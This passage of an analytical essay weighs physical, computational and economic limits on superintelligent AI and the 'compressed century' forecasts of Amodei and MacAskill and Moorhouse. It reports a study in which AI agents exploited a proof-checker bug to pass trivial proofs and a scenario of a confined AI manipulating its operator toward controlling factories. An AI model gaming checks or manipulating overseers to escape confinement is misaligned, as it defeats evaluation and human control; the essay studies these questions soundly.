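Landauer's limit also applies only to erasing information. In the 1950s John von Neumann had speculated that every logical operation must dissipate kT ln 2 of energy, which Lloyd notes was wrong. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, loses information because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. But a gate that also passes on its inputs loses nothing, and in principle it need not release any heat. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could do any computation with reversible gates alone. Landauer's limit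 allows such machines, which von Neumann's would have ruled out, although nobody has yet built one that competes with ordinary chips.

Running a computer colder lowers the minimum energy, but this doesn't help on Earth. A refrigerator has to pump the heat back up to room temperature, and even a perfect one uses as much energy as the colder computer saves. In deep space, where a computer could shed its heat at close to 3 K, the minimum would be about a hundred times lower.

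The same limit is more useful when applied to the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) lists estimates of 10²² to 10²³ operations a second, based on the brain's energy use and Landauer's principle. That is only 10 to 100 times what the data centre already performs. If the estimates are sound, a lack of computing power won't keep AI below the brain's level for long, though someone still has to find the right program. Other methods give estimates from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ operations a second.

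### Lloyd's limit and the speed of light

Energy also limits how fast a computer can run. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E seconds to move to a fully distinguishable state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Every logical operation needs such a change, so Lloyd concludes that no computer can perform more than 2E/πħ operations a second. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor gets only a share of the energy.

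Lloyd applies the formula to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram. Its energy is mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which is roughly what 21 megatons of TNT release. With that energy it could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, more than 10²⁶ times the data centre's rate, even if each bit the centre erases counts as an operation. To reach its maximum rate, the laptop would have to use its whole mass as energy for computing and control all of that energy precisely. Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will ever reach these limits. Ordinary laptops fall far short because nearly all their energy stays in the mass of their particles, and because they use billions of electrons to store each bit.

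The speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, limits how closely the parts of a large computer can work together. A message takes at least 0.04 seconds to cross a computer as wide as the Earth, and in that time a chip running at three billion cycles a second completes more than 100 million cycles. A mind of that size could do a great deal of thinking in each place, but the information its parts received from one another would always be out of date.

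### How close the limits are, and whether they will last

Some physical limits are much closer to present technology. A heat engine cannot turn more than 1 − T₁/T₂ of its heat into work, where T₂ is the temperature of its hot side and T₁ of its cold side. For a power station with steam at 900 K and cooling at 300 K, the maximum is two-thirds. The best coal plants already reach about 47%, so a superintelligence could get at most about 40% more electricity from the same coal at that steam temperature. Energy also limits how long very fast growth can last on one planet. People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every year, it would exceed all of that sunlight in a little over 13 years.

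All these limits assume that the known laws of physics are correct. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* claims that once a computer reaches the limits set by the constants of nature, whether in a decade or a millennium, no human ingenuity can produce a faster one. A sceptic can reply, as the Arbital passage about the tenth century suggests, that every generation has been wrong about some of the laws. But new theories have mostly kept the old predictions wherever people had tested them well. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics to build bridges, although Einstein's replaced it, and no new theory has made a perpetual-motion machine possible. The risk of a surprise is therefore small for a power station and larger for Lloyd's laptop, which would work under conditions far beyond those of any existing computer.

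The Forum post also argues that intelligence cannot make up for a large shortage of resources. It estimates that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, would lose to a grandmaster if it started without its queen. AlphaZero has a rating of about 3500 and a pawn is worth about 200 points, so losing a queen should reduce its strength to about 1500, against a grandmaster's 2500. The general point is reasonable, but the estimate comes from adding up pawn values, and no one had tested it in actual games. AlphaZero learned by playing against an equal opponent, and a program trained to start without a queen might do much better by setting traps.

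### Chaos and prediction

A system is chaotic if small errors in measuring it grow exponentially over time. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, argues that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict. He considers a ball that bounces without friction among three round disks of radius R, with gaps of at least L between them. If the ball is a small distance d off its expected path, it hits a disk at a point where the surface has a slightly different angle, and leaves in a direction that is wrong by at least 2d/R. By the time it reaches the next disk, the error is at least (2L/R)d.

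With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the diameter of an atom, grows after 12 bounces to at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm. That is larger than the disk's radius, so it is no longer possible to predict whether the ball will hit the next disk.

Heninger sets too strict a limit when he adds that quantum mechanics makes it impossible, even in principle, to place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits the product of the errors in position and momentum, and a heavy ball can have a very small error in both. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, the principle would allow a starting error of around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which is small enough to predict about 22 bounces. His conclusion still holds, because ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces.

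In general, the time for which a prediction remains useful grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Guinn (2020), in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, tested this with the equation xₜ = xₜ₋₁² − 1.9, starting from x = 0.5. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ ruined the prediction after 49 steps. Making the error a million times smaller extended this to only 74 steps. The weather behaves similarly. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) states that forecasts more than about 10 days ahead are worse than the local historical average.

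A bound can still hold when a forecast fails. Guinn notes that x in his equation always stays between −2 and 2, and a very rough measurement is enough to know this. Heninger and Johnson add that the statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable, just as a town's climate is predictable even when its weather isn't. In more complicated systems, though, the statistics can also change unpredictably.

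### Problems whose cost grows exponentially

Computation also limits search. If a computer has to check every possible selection from a set of items, each additional item doubles the work. At 10²¹ steps a second, a computer could check all the selections from 94 items in a year. A computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more items in that time. Lloyd estimates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that all the matter in the universe could have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations since the universe began, which would be enough for just under 400 items.

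Guinn looked for the same pattern in chess. He had the program Stockfish choose moves in 100 mid-game positions, limiting how many later positions it could examine, and compared its choices with the three best moves from a search of 2³⁴ positions. A search of 2³⁰ positions, about a billion, was no more likely to find a good move than one of 2²³, about eight million. From this and the evidence on chaos, he concludes that machines with vastly more computing power may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning.

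Guinn's chess result shows that one program gains little from more search, but it doesn't show that chess players have reached a ceiling. Guinn reports that AlphaZero decisively beat Stockfish in a thousand-game match. It won by judging positions better, while examining about a thousand times fewer of them each second. Even a small advantage can be decisive. Guinn estimates that a player who finds a better move only 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60% to 70% of games.

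Many problems also require exponential computation only in the worst cases or when the answer must be perfect. No known method quickly finds the shortest route through every possible set of points. Yet in 2006 a team of mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points in a problem from chip manufacturing, and proved that it was the shortest. For everyday deliveries, a route that is 2% too long is good enough. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, because there are too many possible games, but that it would not need to.

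A useful bound would need a problem that is hard to solve and has no good approximate solution. Genewein and colleagues say that theorists know much less about such problems. They add that for many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation can be may be to find it and run it. Wolfram described the same obstacle for other computations, and here it weakens the case for an upper limit.

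### Room above human ability

Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has limits but replies that nothing shows humans are near them. His main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers gave probabilities for political events. The organisers scored each forecast from 0 (perfect) to 2, with random guessing scoring 0.5. In the first year the best participants, whom they called superforecasters, scored 0.25, and the others scored 0.37. By the end of the second year the superforecasters had improved to 0.07. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were better than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead, and they outperformed professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

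If people with ordinary brains and public information can improve that much, most people were probably not close to the limit already. The evidence is weaker for the long term. Sotala quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein on an earlier study by Philip Tetlock, in which experts forecast political events years ahead no better than newspaper readers did. Kahneman and Klein think this task is impossible. They argue that no one could have predicted the twentieth century, because Hitler, Stalin and Mao might each have been born a girl. The superforecasters' results show room for improvement in forecasts of a year or so, which doesn't establish that anyone could forecast a century.

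*chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would apply equally well to humans. Humans live in the same chaotic world as chimpanzees and cannot predict next month's weather either, but only humans have built cities. Unpredictability can therefore limit one skill without preventing a very large difference in power.

### Steering a system without predicting it

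An agent may also be able to control a system that it cannot predict. Heninger notes that professional pinball players keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table by catching it with the flippers and aiming it at ramps that bring it back. His limit of 12 bounces applies to a ball that nobody touches after launch. If a player could instead measure the ball's path to within a hundredth of a millimetre before each bounce, the error after the bounce would be about a twentieth of a millimetre, and a slight push could correct it. By repeating this, the player could keep the ball among the disks for as long as she liked. Chaos makes this control easier because small pushes have large effects.

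AI Impacts concedes that humans might be controllable even if they aren't predictable. Its researchers had argued that brains are partly chaotic, so even a perfect copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. This would make it hard to manipulate someone by simulating their exact response to every sentence. But salespeople and cult leaders manipulate people without such a simulation, by watching how a person reacts and adjusting what they say.

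Steering requires repeated contact with the system and time to react. AI Impacts describes a plan that has neither. A confined AI says something to its operator, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets, starting a chain of events that ends with the AI controlling factories. No intelligence could plan such a chain in advance, because chaos would break it at some point. Chaos rules out long plans that nobody can correct along the way, but an AI with internet access could correct its plans continually.

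### Drexler's exploratory engineering

Physics can also support lower limits on what future technology will be able to do. In the 1980s and 1990s, the engineer K. Eric Drexler developed a method he called exploratory engineering, which means designing a device that nobody can yet build, using only well-established physics and leaving wide margins wherever the calculations are uncertain. If the design is sound, future makers will be able to do at least as well, and probably better.

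Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a mechanical computer made of carbon rods a few atoms wide that slide past one another. Knobs on one rod can block another, so the position of each rod determines which others can move, and this is enough to make a logic gate. Drexler calculated that a processor with about a million such parts would fit in a cube 400 nanometres wide, carry out about a billion instructions a second and use about 60 nanowatts. He expected other kinds of computer to be better, but chose this one because moving rods are easier to analyse than electrons in tiny circuits, and any design that works is enough to set a lower limit on what computers could achieve.

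At 60 nanowatts, each instruction would use about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. The chips in the data centre example use about 10⁻¹² joules per operation. If an instruction and an operation do about the same amount of work, Drexler's computer would be roughly 17,000 times more efficient. Each instruction would still use about 20,000 times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. If the design would work and someone could build it, the best possible efficiency of a computer that erases bits lies somewhere between Drexler's design and Landauer's limit.

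Drexler had proposed molecular assemblers, machines that would build products by guiding molecules into place. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that no one could make them. He said an assembler would need many tiny arms to control all the atoms around a reaction. Because the arms would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they carried would stick to them.

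Drexler and Smalley debated this objection in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, and neither persuaded the other. Drexler replied that his assemblers had no such fingers. They would hold reactive molecules and bring them together in the right position. He pointed out that ribosomes, the parts of living cells that make proteins, already assemble molecules precisely without fingers. Smalley answered that such biological machinery needs water, and that chemistry in water cannot produce many of the materials Drexler wanted.

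Ribosomes are a good answer to the claim that no molecular machine can build complicated products, but a much weaker answer to Smalley's doubts about machines that build diamond in a vacuum, because nothing in nature does this. In 2003 a Japanese group used the tip of a microscope to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put them back by mechanical force alone. This shows that sticking doesn't always prevent a tool from placing atoms, but moving one atom at a time is very far from manufacturing. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate such systems would be. A single overlooked design fault or missing manufacturing step would be enough to undermine Drexler's lower limit, so it is less secure than Landauer's upper limit.

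### Bostrom's technological maturity

Bostrom defines technological maturity as a civilisation having productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible levels. He also conjectures that if research never effectively stops, people or their successors will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He can therefore discuss where technology ends up without predicting when or how it will get there.

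Designs like Drexler's show some of what a mature civilisation could do, and laws of nature show some of what it couldn't. Because the universe is expanding, for example, nothing that leaves the Earth today can ever reach a galaxy more than about 16 billion light years away. But the range between these limits is enormous, and nobody knows the feasible maximum for most technologies, so the concept of maturity doesn't supply a number. It also doesn't measure how good the outcome is. Bostrom counts a civilisation that reaches maturity and then uses its powers badly as one of the ways humanity's future could fail.

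### The theoretical ceiling on intelligence

Intelligence itself has a theoretical maximum under one mathematical definition. Genewein and colleagues use a score proposed by two of their number, Legg and Marcus Hutter. The score rates an agent by its average performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the agent's expected total reward there, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe has about a thousandth of the weight of one that takes 10.

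Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible average score, although a specialised program may beat it at a particular task. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a possible world, and gives simpler ones a higher probability. It updates these probabilities as it makes observations, and always takes the action with the highest expected long-term reward.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can carry out its calculations. Genewein and colleagues say that computable agents can approximate it from below and improve with more computing power. The simplest approximations need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each steady improvement. AIXI also cannot treat itself as part of its environment, because it considers only computable worlds and is not itself computable. Recent work has extended the theory to deal with this.

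Intelligence in this sense has a maximum, and even the best possible agent has to learn from evidence. We can't infer from this ceiling how far above humans the maximum is in the situations that matter to people, because an average over all computable environments includes countless worlds that nobody will encounter. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell from either AIXI or the physical limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing. But they think AI is unlikely to stop at or near the human level, especially if many systems work together.

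### Frictions on the way to the ceiling

How far AI advances in practice may depend more on obstacles along the way than on the limits set by physics and computation. Genewein and colleagues list seven such obstacles, each with something that might offset it.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The supply of good new text grows more slowly than the models | Simulations and data that AI systems generate |
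| Resources | Investment, chips and energy cannot keep growing at the recent rate | Revenue from AI and more efficient models |
| Method | Large neural networks turn out to be insufficient | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Learning directly from the world, or large groups of AI systems |
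| Evaluation | Developers cannot measure ability above the human level | AI systems that write and check tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Governments or the public demand limits | Economic and military competition |

They don't estimate how large any of these effects will be, and treat each as an open research question. They leave open the possibility that a shortage of data won't slow progress at all. If progress comes mainly from more computing power and larger models, they say, it may be possible to generate data at a similar pace, and a shortage would then slow progress but not fundamentally block it. They think that research getting harder may slow progress only slightly, unless AI progress stops before AI systems become useful research assistants.

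The abstraction barrier is the most speculative proposed limit. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern AI model on the usual amount of text, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could work out general relativity. They are probably right, but this is weak evidence of a barrier specific to machines, because people before Newton couldn't have done it either. Reaching general relativity took more than two centuries of new mathematics and measurements. A fair test would also let the model run experiments. If new concepts do require experiments, AI could improve its understanding of the world only as fast as those experiments allow.

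There is better evidence for the evaluation problem. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Davide Paglieri and his colleagues had a group of AI agents prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, and other agents used it on problems that nobody had solved. Some agents objected, tried to alert the conference's organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers think these agents could have stopped the cheating if they had been able to punish it or contact the experimenters. People could still recognise the false proofs here, but for work beyond human ability, developers might not notice that the scores had stopped measuring real progress.

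## The case for a century of scientific progress in a decade

Most physical limits on computing are so far away that science could speed up enormously without reaching them. Optimists call such a speed-up, a century of progress in a decade, the "compressed century."

The philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, illustrate that pace in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) by imagining the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. People would first walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. But human thought would not speed up with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century at its ordinary pace while awake for only an hour and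 forty minutes a day.

### The system Amodei assumes

The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote about a "compressed 21st century" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He sets aside when advanced AI will arrive and asks what could happen in the five to ten years afterwards.

Amodei's forecast period begins when what he calls powerful AI arrives, meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and engineering. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, works alone on tasks for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment or tell people which experiments to run. Millions of copies run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

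This is a much higher standard than AGI, so expecting AGI in 2028 is not by itself a reason to expect the compressed century to start that year.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei thinks such a system would not transform the world in days, because building hardware and running experiments take time. At the other extreme, he finds it equally implausible that data or social habits already limit progress so much that extra intelligence would add very little. He can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster.

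Amodei borrows an idea from economics to find a position between them. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, so economists would say that the marginal return to pilots is low. He proposes to think about intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task and over what period. He lists five things that could run short when intelligence is plentiful.

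- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligence might do little better until someone built a larger accelerator.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict much further ahead.
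- Laws, habits and governments slow things down, and a well-behaved AI would not break the law or harm people to get around them.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

Amodei expects all but the last of these to weaken with time, as AI finds ways around them. An AI that has to wait for animal experiments, for example, might invent a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. A list of today's obstacles is therefore a good guide to the first year or two after powerful AI arrives, but it isn't enough to predict the speed of science ten years after.

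### Fifty to a hundred years of biology

Amodei's most detailed estimate is for biology, where he used to work. He thinks a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of progress in the field. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, cheap genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. If AI produced ten such discoveries a year instead of one, five to ten years would yield as many as human biologists would make in 50 to 100 years.

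The estimate depends on that factor of ten, for which Amodei gives several reasons. The same few researchers often make more than one of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the projects were small and unfashionable, so money was not the main constraint. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on them in parallel. Some also came years later than they could have. He notes that biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

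These are reasonable grounds for expecting a large speed-up, but they don't establish its size. Researchers who make several discoveries may also have the best-equipped laboratories. CRISPR is a weaker example than it appears. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 but recognised them as part of an immune system only in the mid-2000s, after other groups had sequenced enough viruses to find matching stretches of DNA. Part of the delay was therefore a wait for data, which Amodei himself lists among the things that intelligence cannot replace.

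He also explains why he doesn't expect more. He is "very skeptical" that AI could produce 100 years of progress in one year, but is open to 1,000 years in five to ten. 1,000 years in ten is the same average speed as 100 in one, but the longer period leaves time for more experiments that have to be done in sequence. If a treatment needs six rounds of experiments and each round takes three months, it will take 18 months however many geniuses plan it. Ten years leave time for 40 such rounds, and thousands of projects could run in parallel.

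An obvious objection is that a new drug usually spends years in clinical trials. Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a drug with ten times the effect needs about a hundredth as many patients. He points out that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and thinks a year from start to finish would be feasible for very effective drugs. This answer is strong for infections but weak for ageing, where the benefits and side effects may take decades to appear. Amodei hopes reliable biological markers of ageing would shorten the wait.

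Some of his predictions exceed what a century of progress at the present pace would deliver. He says cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year and that AI could cut them by 95% or more. At 2% a year, the rate would fall to about 13% of today's level in a century, and reaching 5% would take nearly 150 years. He also expects human lifespan to double to 150, partly because life expectancy roughly doubled in the twentieth century. As he admits, that gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, and slowing ageing is a different problem. He bases the prediction on the general trend, not on a known method.

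Amodei is less confident outside biology and neuroscience. Economies involve many more human constraints, and he calls growth of 20% a year in developing countries a "dream scenario". He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour peace or democracy.

### What changed in the second essay

In January 2026 Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay mostly about dangers, that the world will "likely" get a century of scientific and economic progress in a decade if it deals with the main risks. In his first essay, he had predicted a century's progress in biology and medicine. He had also changed his mind about AI that helps build better AI. In 2024 he discussed it in a footnote and expected it to matter less than people might imagine, but by 2026 he thought it was already speeding up Anthropic's work considerably.

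The economic half of the new claim has much less support. Amodei writes that his first essay suggested sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year, without mentioning that the figure was a best case for developing countries. Even that range falls short of a century of growth in a decade. If income per person normally grows by 2% a year, it multiplies by about 7.2 in a century, and matching that in ten years would require growth of about 22% a year. Ten years of growth at 10% to 20% would equal roughly 48 to 92 years at the normal rate.

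He adds in a note that many effects on society may come a few years after the technology. A decade of very fast discovery could therefore end with much of the benefit still to come.

### How fast AI research effort is growing

MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar conclusion without examining individual discoveries. They estimate how fast the total amount of thinking devoted to research could grow, and then ask how much progress that thinking would produce.

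AI research effort here means the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would be needed to match the contribution of all the AI systems then running. Two trends increase it. The computing hardware available for running models has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the cost of running a model of fixed ability has fallen about tenfold a year. Together, these trends allow about 25 times as many copies to run each year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

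MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI effort is growing more than 500 times faster than human effort. They get this by dividing the yearly growth rates. AI effort grows 25-fold a year, or 2,400%, and human effort grows 4%, so the ratio is 600. Comparing doubling times gives a ratio of only about 80, since AI effort doubles in about two and a half months at these rates and human effort in nearly 18 years. By either measure, AI effort would soon dominate once it caught up. If AI and human researchers contributed equally at the start, AI effort would be 625 times its starting level two years later.

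The tenfold fall in running costs is the less certain of the two trends. MacAskill and Moorhouse support it by noting that the price of matching OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a general-knowledge test fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens (word fragments) in less than three years. Genewein and colleagues cite later studies in which the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 13 each year, but they warn that price competition explains part of this. Their deliberately cautious estimate for all the trends together, including growing investment, is about tenfold growth a year. Over a decade, that would still be enough to run ten billion copies for every copy running today, which is more than the number of living people.

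No trend this steep can continue indefinitely, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also set out a conservative scenario for the ten years after AI matches human researchers. In it, developers can no longer increase the computing power used for training, and AI does not speed up its own development. Efficiency still improves by a factor of 2.5 each year, and the hardware for running models doubles each year. AI research effort then grows about fivefold a year, or by a factor of ten million over ten years. Their aggressive scenario gives a factor of about a hundred trillion. A later passage in the paper gives the conservative figure as ten billion, but the tables and main calculation use ten million.

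The decade again begins only when AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely within two decades and possible in well under one.

### The research production function

More research effort doesn't produce discoveries in proportion. Economists describe the relationship with a research production function, and a common form is:

g = a S^L A^(−b)

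Here g is the yearly growth rate of knowledge, S is research effort, A is the stock of knowledge, and a is a constant. Since nobody can measure knowledge directly, economists usually infer A from how productive the economy is.

The exponent L describes crowding, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call the "stepping on toes" effect. Two teams may make the same discovery, and a hundredth team may have only poor ideas left to try. If L = 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, but if L = 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times the effort.

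The exponent b describes how much harder discoveries become as knowledge grows, an effect called "fishing out". If b = 1, doubling knowledge halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. With L = 1, keeping growth steady would then take twice as many researchers.

The best-known evidence for fishing out comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate in a field by the number of researchers working on it, and found that it had fallen almost everywhere they looked. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the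 same rate.

### A worked example

Suppose that without AI, research effort would grow continuously at 4% a year for a century. It would end up about 55 times larger than today. How much effort would produce the same progress in ten years?

Rearranging the equation shows that A^b rises each year by a × b × S^L. Two routes with the same starting and ending knowledge therefore require the same total S^L over their years.

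With today's effort set at 1, if L = 1, the total over the century is (e⁴ − 1)/0.04, or about 1,340. Reaching that total in ten years requires about 134 times today's effort every year. If L = 0.5, the century's total of S^0.5 is (e² − 1)/0.02, or about 319. Reaching that in ten years requires S^0.5 to be about 32 each year, so S has to be about 1,000 times today's effort.

Making a century of progress in a decade therefore takes far more than ten times today's number of researchers. Even with no crowding, the average effort over the human century would be 13.4 times today's, so fitting the same total effort into a decade would take an average of 134 times today's. The value of b doesn't affect this result, because the later discoveries are equally hard whether people reach them in a hundred years or in ten.

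Effort is more likely to grow through the decade than to jump on the first day. If it grew steadily, it would have to end the decade about 900 times larger than it began with L = 1, or about 27,000 times larger with L = 0.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a similar equation with their own values and get a factor of at least 600.

The table gives results for three values of L. The last two columns show how many years of ordinary progress would occur in a decade if research effort grew steadily by the stated total.

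| L | Constant effort needed for a century in a decade | Progress if effort grows 10 million times | Progress if effort grows 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 times today's | 310 years | 152 years |
| 0.5 | about 1,000 times | 219 years | 83 years |
| 0.25 | about 87,000 times | 86 years | 33 years |

The middle column shows the conservative scenario, for which MacAskill and Moorhouse report over three hundred years of progress, close to the result for L = 1. Their conclusion holds even with considerable crowding and fails only if L is below about 0.27.

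The case for a century of progress in a decade is less secure if computing hardware stops growing. The post announcing *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* on the forum LessWrong says that the result holds even if computing power stops scaling completely. But the conservative scenario stops only the growth of training, and assumes a thousand times more hardware for running the models. Without that hardware, effort would grow only 10,000 times, as in the last column, and whether a century fits into the decade would depend on L.

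### What the equation leaves out

The equation treats effort as the only input to research. In the past, a new researcher usually came with a bench, instruments and a budget for materials, so estimates of L from historical data include the contribution of that equipment. A million more copies of an AI would come with none of these. If a shortage of experiments limits progress, the return to extra thinking could be much lower than expected from L, and it could fall further as more thinking is added.

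Increases of this size are also unprecedented. American research effort grew a little over twentyfold between the 1930s and the 2010s, while the conservative scenario multiplies effort by ten million. An exponent that fits the historical data may not hold for an increase that large.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the need for experiments and equipment would slow progress, but they don't expect this to prevent a century of progress in a decade, for three reasons. First, AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the most informative experiments and analysing the results. Second, AI systems would have advantages that no human researcher has, such as mastering many fields at once or studying one problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes. Third, the overall pace is an average over all fields, so very fast progress in mathematics, computer science and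 simulation could make up for slow progress elsewhere.

The argument from averages is correct, but it changes the meaning of the claim. If half of all progress normally comes from fields that AI cannot speed up, the other half would have to advance by nearly 200 years to bring the average to 100. MacAskill and Moorhouse say there could be a century of progress overall even with none in medicine. That outcome would make their claim true but Amodei's, which is about biology, false.

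To allow for the remaining obstacles, they raise the required growth in effort from about 1,000 times to 10,000 times. They assume this extra factor of ten rather than derive it. It would be enough if the need for experiments only made thinking less productive, but no factor would be enough if some experiments were slow and indispensable.

### How far the optimists go

These writers are forecasting, but some of their reasoning also sets a bound. Amodei argues that some experiments must be done in sequence, which sets a minimum time for any project whose steps are known, and he uses this to reject the fastest scenarios. MacAskill and Moorhouse set no such limit on speed. They think a century of progress in a decade, "or far more", is more likely than not if AI reaches human level at research and nobody agrees to slow down. They give only about even odds that AI improving its own software would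 make progress accelerate, and they grant that AI might matter no more than the personal computer or the internet.

AI researchers as a group were less sure. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed them about the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent put the chance that this argument was broadly right between 41% and 60%.

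Noah Smith argued in Noahpinion in October 2026 that AI removes the main limit on research, the supply of trained human brains. He cites Ekerdt and Wu, who estimated in 2024 that the expansion of American research had lowered the average ability of researchers by 37% to 53%, because most of the ablest people were already researchers. Copies of an AI would not get worse as their number grew, and they would not need decades of training to reach the edge of a field. This suggests that some of the decline in research productivity that Bloom and his colleagues measured comes from the limits of human researchers rather than from nature. On their figures, though, even a 53% fall in ability would account for only about 14 years of that decline.

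Smith also expects AI to cut by at least a factor of ten the time between an experimental result and a theory that explains it. He notes that Max Planck took a couple of years to explain the measured spectrum of hot bodies, and that James Watson and Francis Crick needed about a year to work out the structure of DNA once they had the data. AI could save most of that time, but it would not make the measurements any faster by doing so.

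His forecast is more modest than the others. He expects "the next few decades" to be an amazing time for science, which could be true even if progress sped up by much less than tenfold. He also assumes that civilisation survives, though the same abilities could help bioterrorists. He accepts that AI may reach diminishing returns, and that some essential part of research, perhaps long-term conceptual thinking, may still need people. He thinks this need might last much longer, but would bet against it.

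## The case that bottlenecks cap the speed of change

Critics of the compressed century can accept nearly everything the optimists say about how much thinking AI will supply. They argue that progress also needs experiments, materials, buildings and permissions, and that extra thinking helps less and less while these stay scarce. Amodei lists similar limits, but he expects AI to find ways around most of them in time. The critics expect this to take much longer, and two formulas explain most of their reasoning.

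### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that adding processors would speed up computers less than many people hoped, because part of every program has to run one step at a time. The formula that now has his name applies to any process with a part that nobody can speed up:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that a new technology affects, and s is how many times faster the technology makes that work.

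Suppose a new drug takes ten years, and six of those are clinical trials that nobody can shorten. The other four years are mostly thinking, so p = 0.4. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, those four years become about five months and the drug arrives after 6.4 years. If the thinking took no time at all, the drug would arrive after six years, 1.67 times faster than before, and further improvements in AI couldn't shorten that.

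This is a true bound, but it depends heavily on the trials taking six years. If someone found a safe way to finish them in three, the maximum speed-up would double to 3.33. The law limits how soon one drug can arrive, which is different from how many drugs can arrive each year.

### When inputs are poor substitutes

Economists use a production function to ask the same question about a whole economy. Suppose output Y depends equally on cognitive work C and on everything else, P:

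Y = (½C^ρ + ½P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is zero, the economy needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If σ is 1 or more, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other.

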